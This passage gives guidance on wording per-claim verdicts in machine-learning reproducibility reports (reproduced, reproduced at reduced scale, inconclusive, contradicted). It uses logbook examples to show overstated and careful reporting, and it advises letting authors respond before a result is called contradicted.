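A report should give a verdict on each claim instead of one for the whole paper. Four wordings cover most cases:

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | The target result matched within the tolerance, at the original scale | "Our reimplementation of A averaged 84.0% over five seeds, against a published 84.3%." |
| Reproduced at reduced scale | The effect appeared in a smaller version of the same experiment | "With a tenth of the training photographs, A beat B by 1.0 point. We did not test the full set." |
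| Inconclusive | The result missed, but a control also failed or the noise was too large to tell | "A scored 82.1%, but our B was also two points below its published score." |
| Contradicted | The controls passed, and the result is incompatible with a specific claim | "With 30 tuning trials each and ten seeds, A averaged 84.3% and B 84.5%. The reported lead of 1.2 points did not appear." |

The report should also say whether the study was a rerun or a reimplementation, because "reproduced" means much less for a rerun. It is better to avoid "failed to reproduce", because some readers will think the experiment gave a different answer and others will think the code crashed.

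Claims that nobody tested need their own label. In the ICML challenge, JIghomena examined a paper on diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order. JIghomena gave five maths problems to a commercial model and never varied the order in which it wrote, yet the logbook lists five claims as reproduced at toy scale. "Not tested" would have been accurate for any claim about word order.

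Another logbook, *Release-code audit*, handled a similar difficulty better. The released repository held three notebooks with stored outputs, but no list of required software and no complete mapping from notebook cells to the paper's figures. The auditor read the code without running it, explained why, and added that a substitute run would be only a proxy and should not be called a reproduction.

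The verdict "contradicted" needs the most care, because readers may take it as a judgement on the authors. The sentence that gives this verdict should name the number or comparison that failed, the controls that passed and the test conditions. Before publishing it, the reproducer should send the authors the code and results and allow them a reasonable time to answer. Any explanation they offer should appear next to the verdict, even if the reproducer doesn't accept it.
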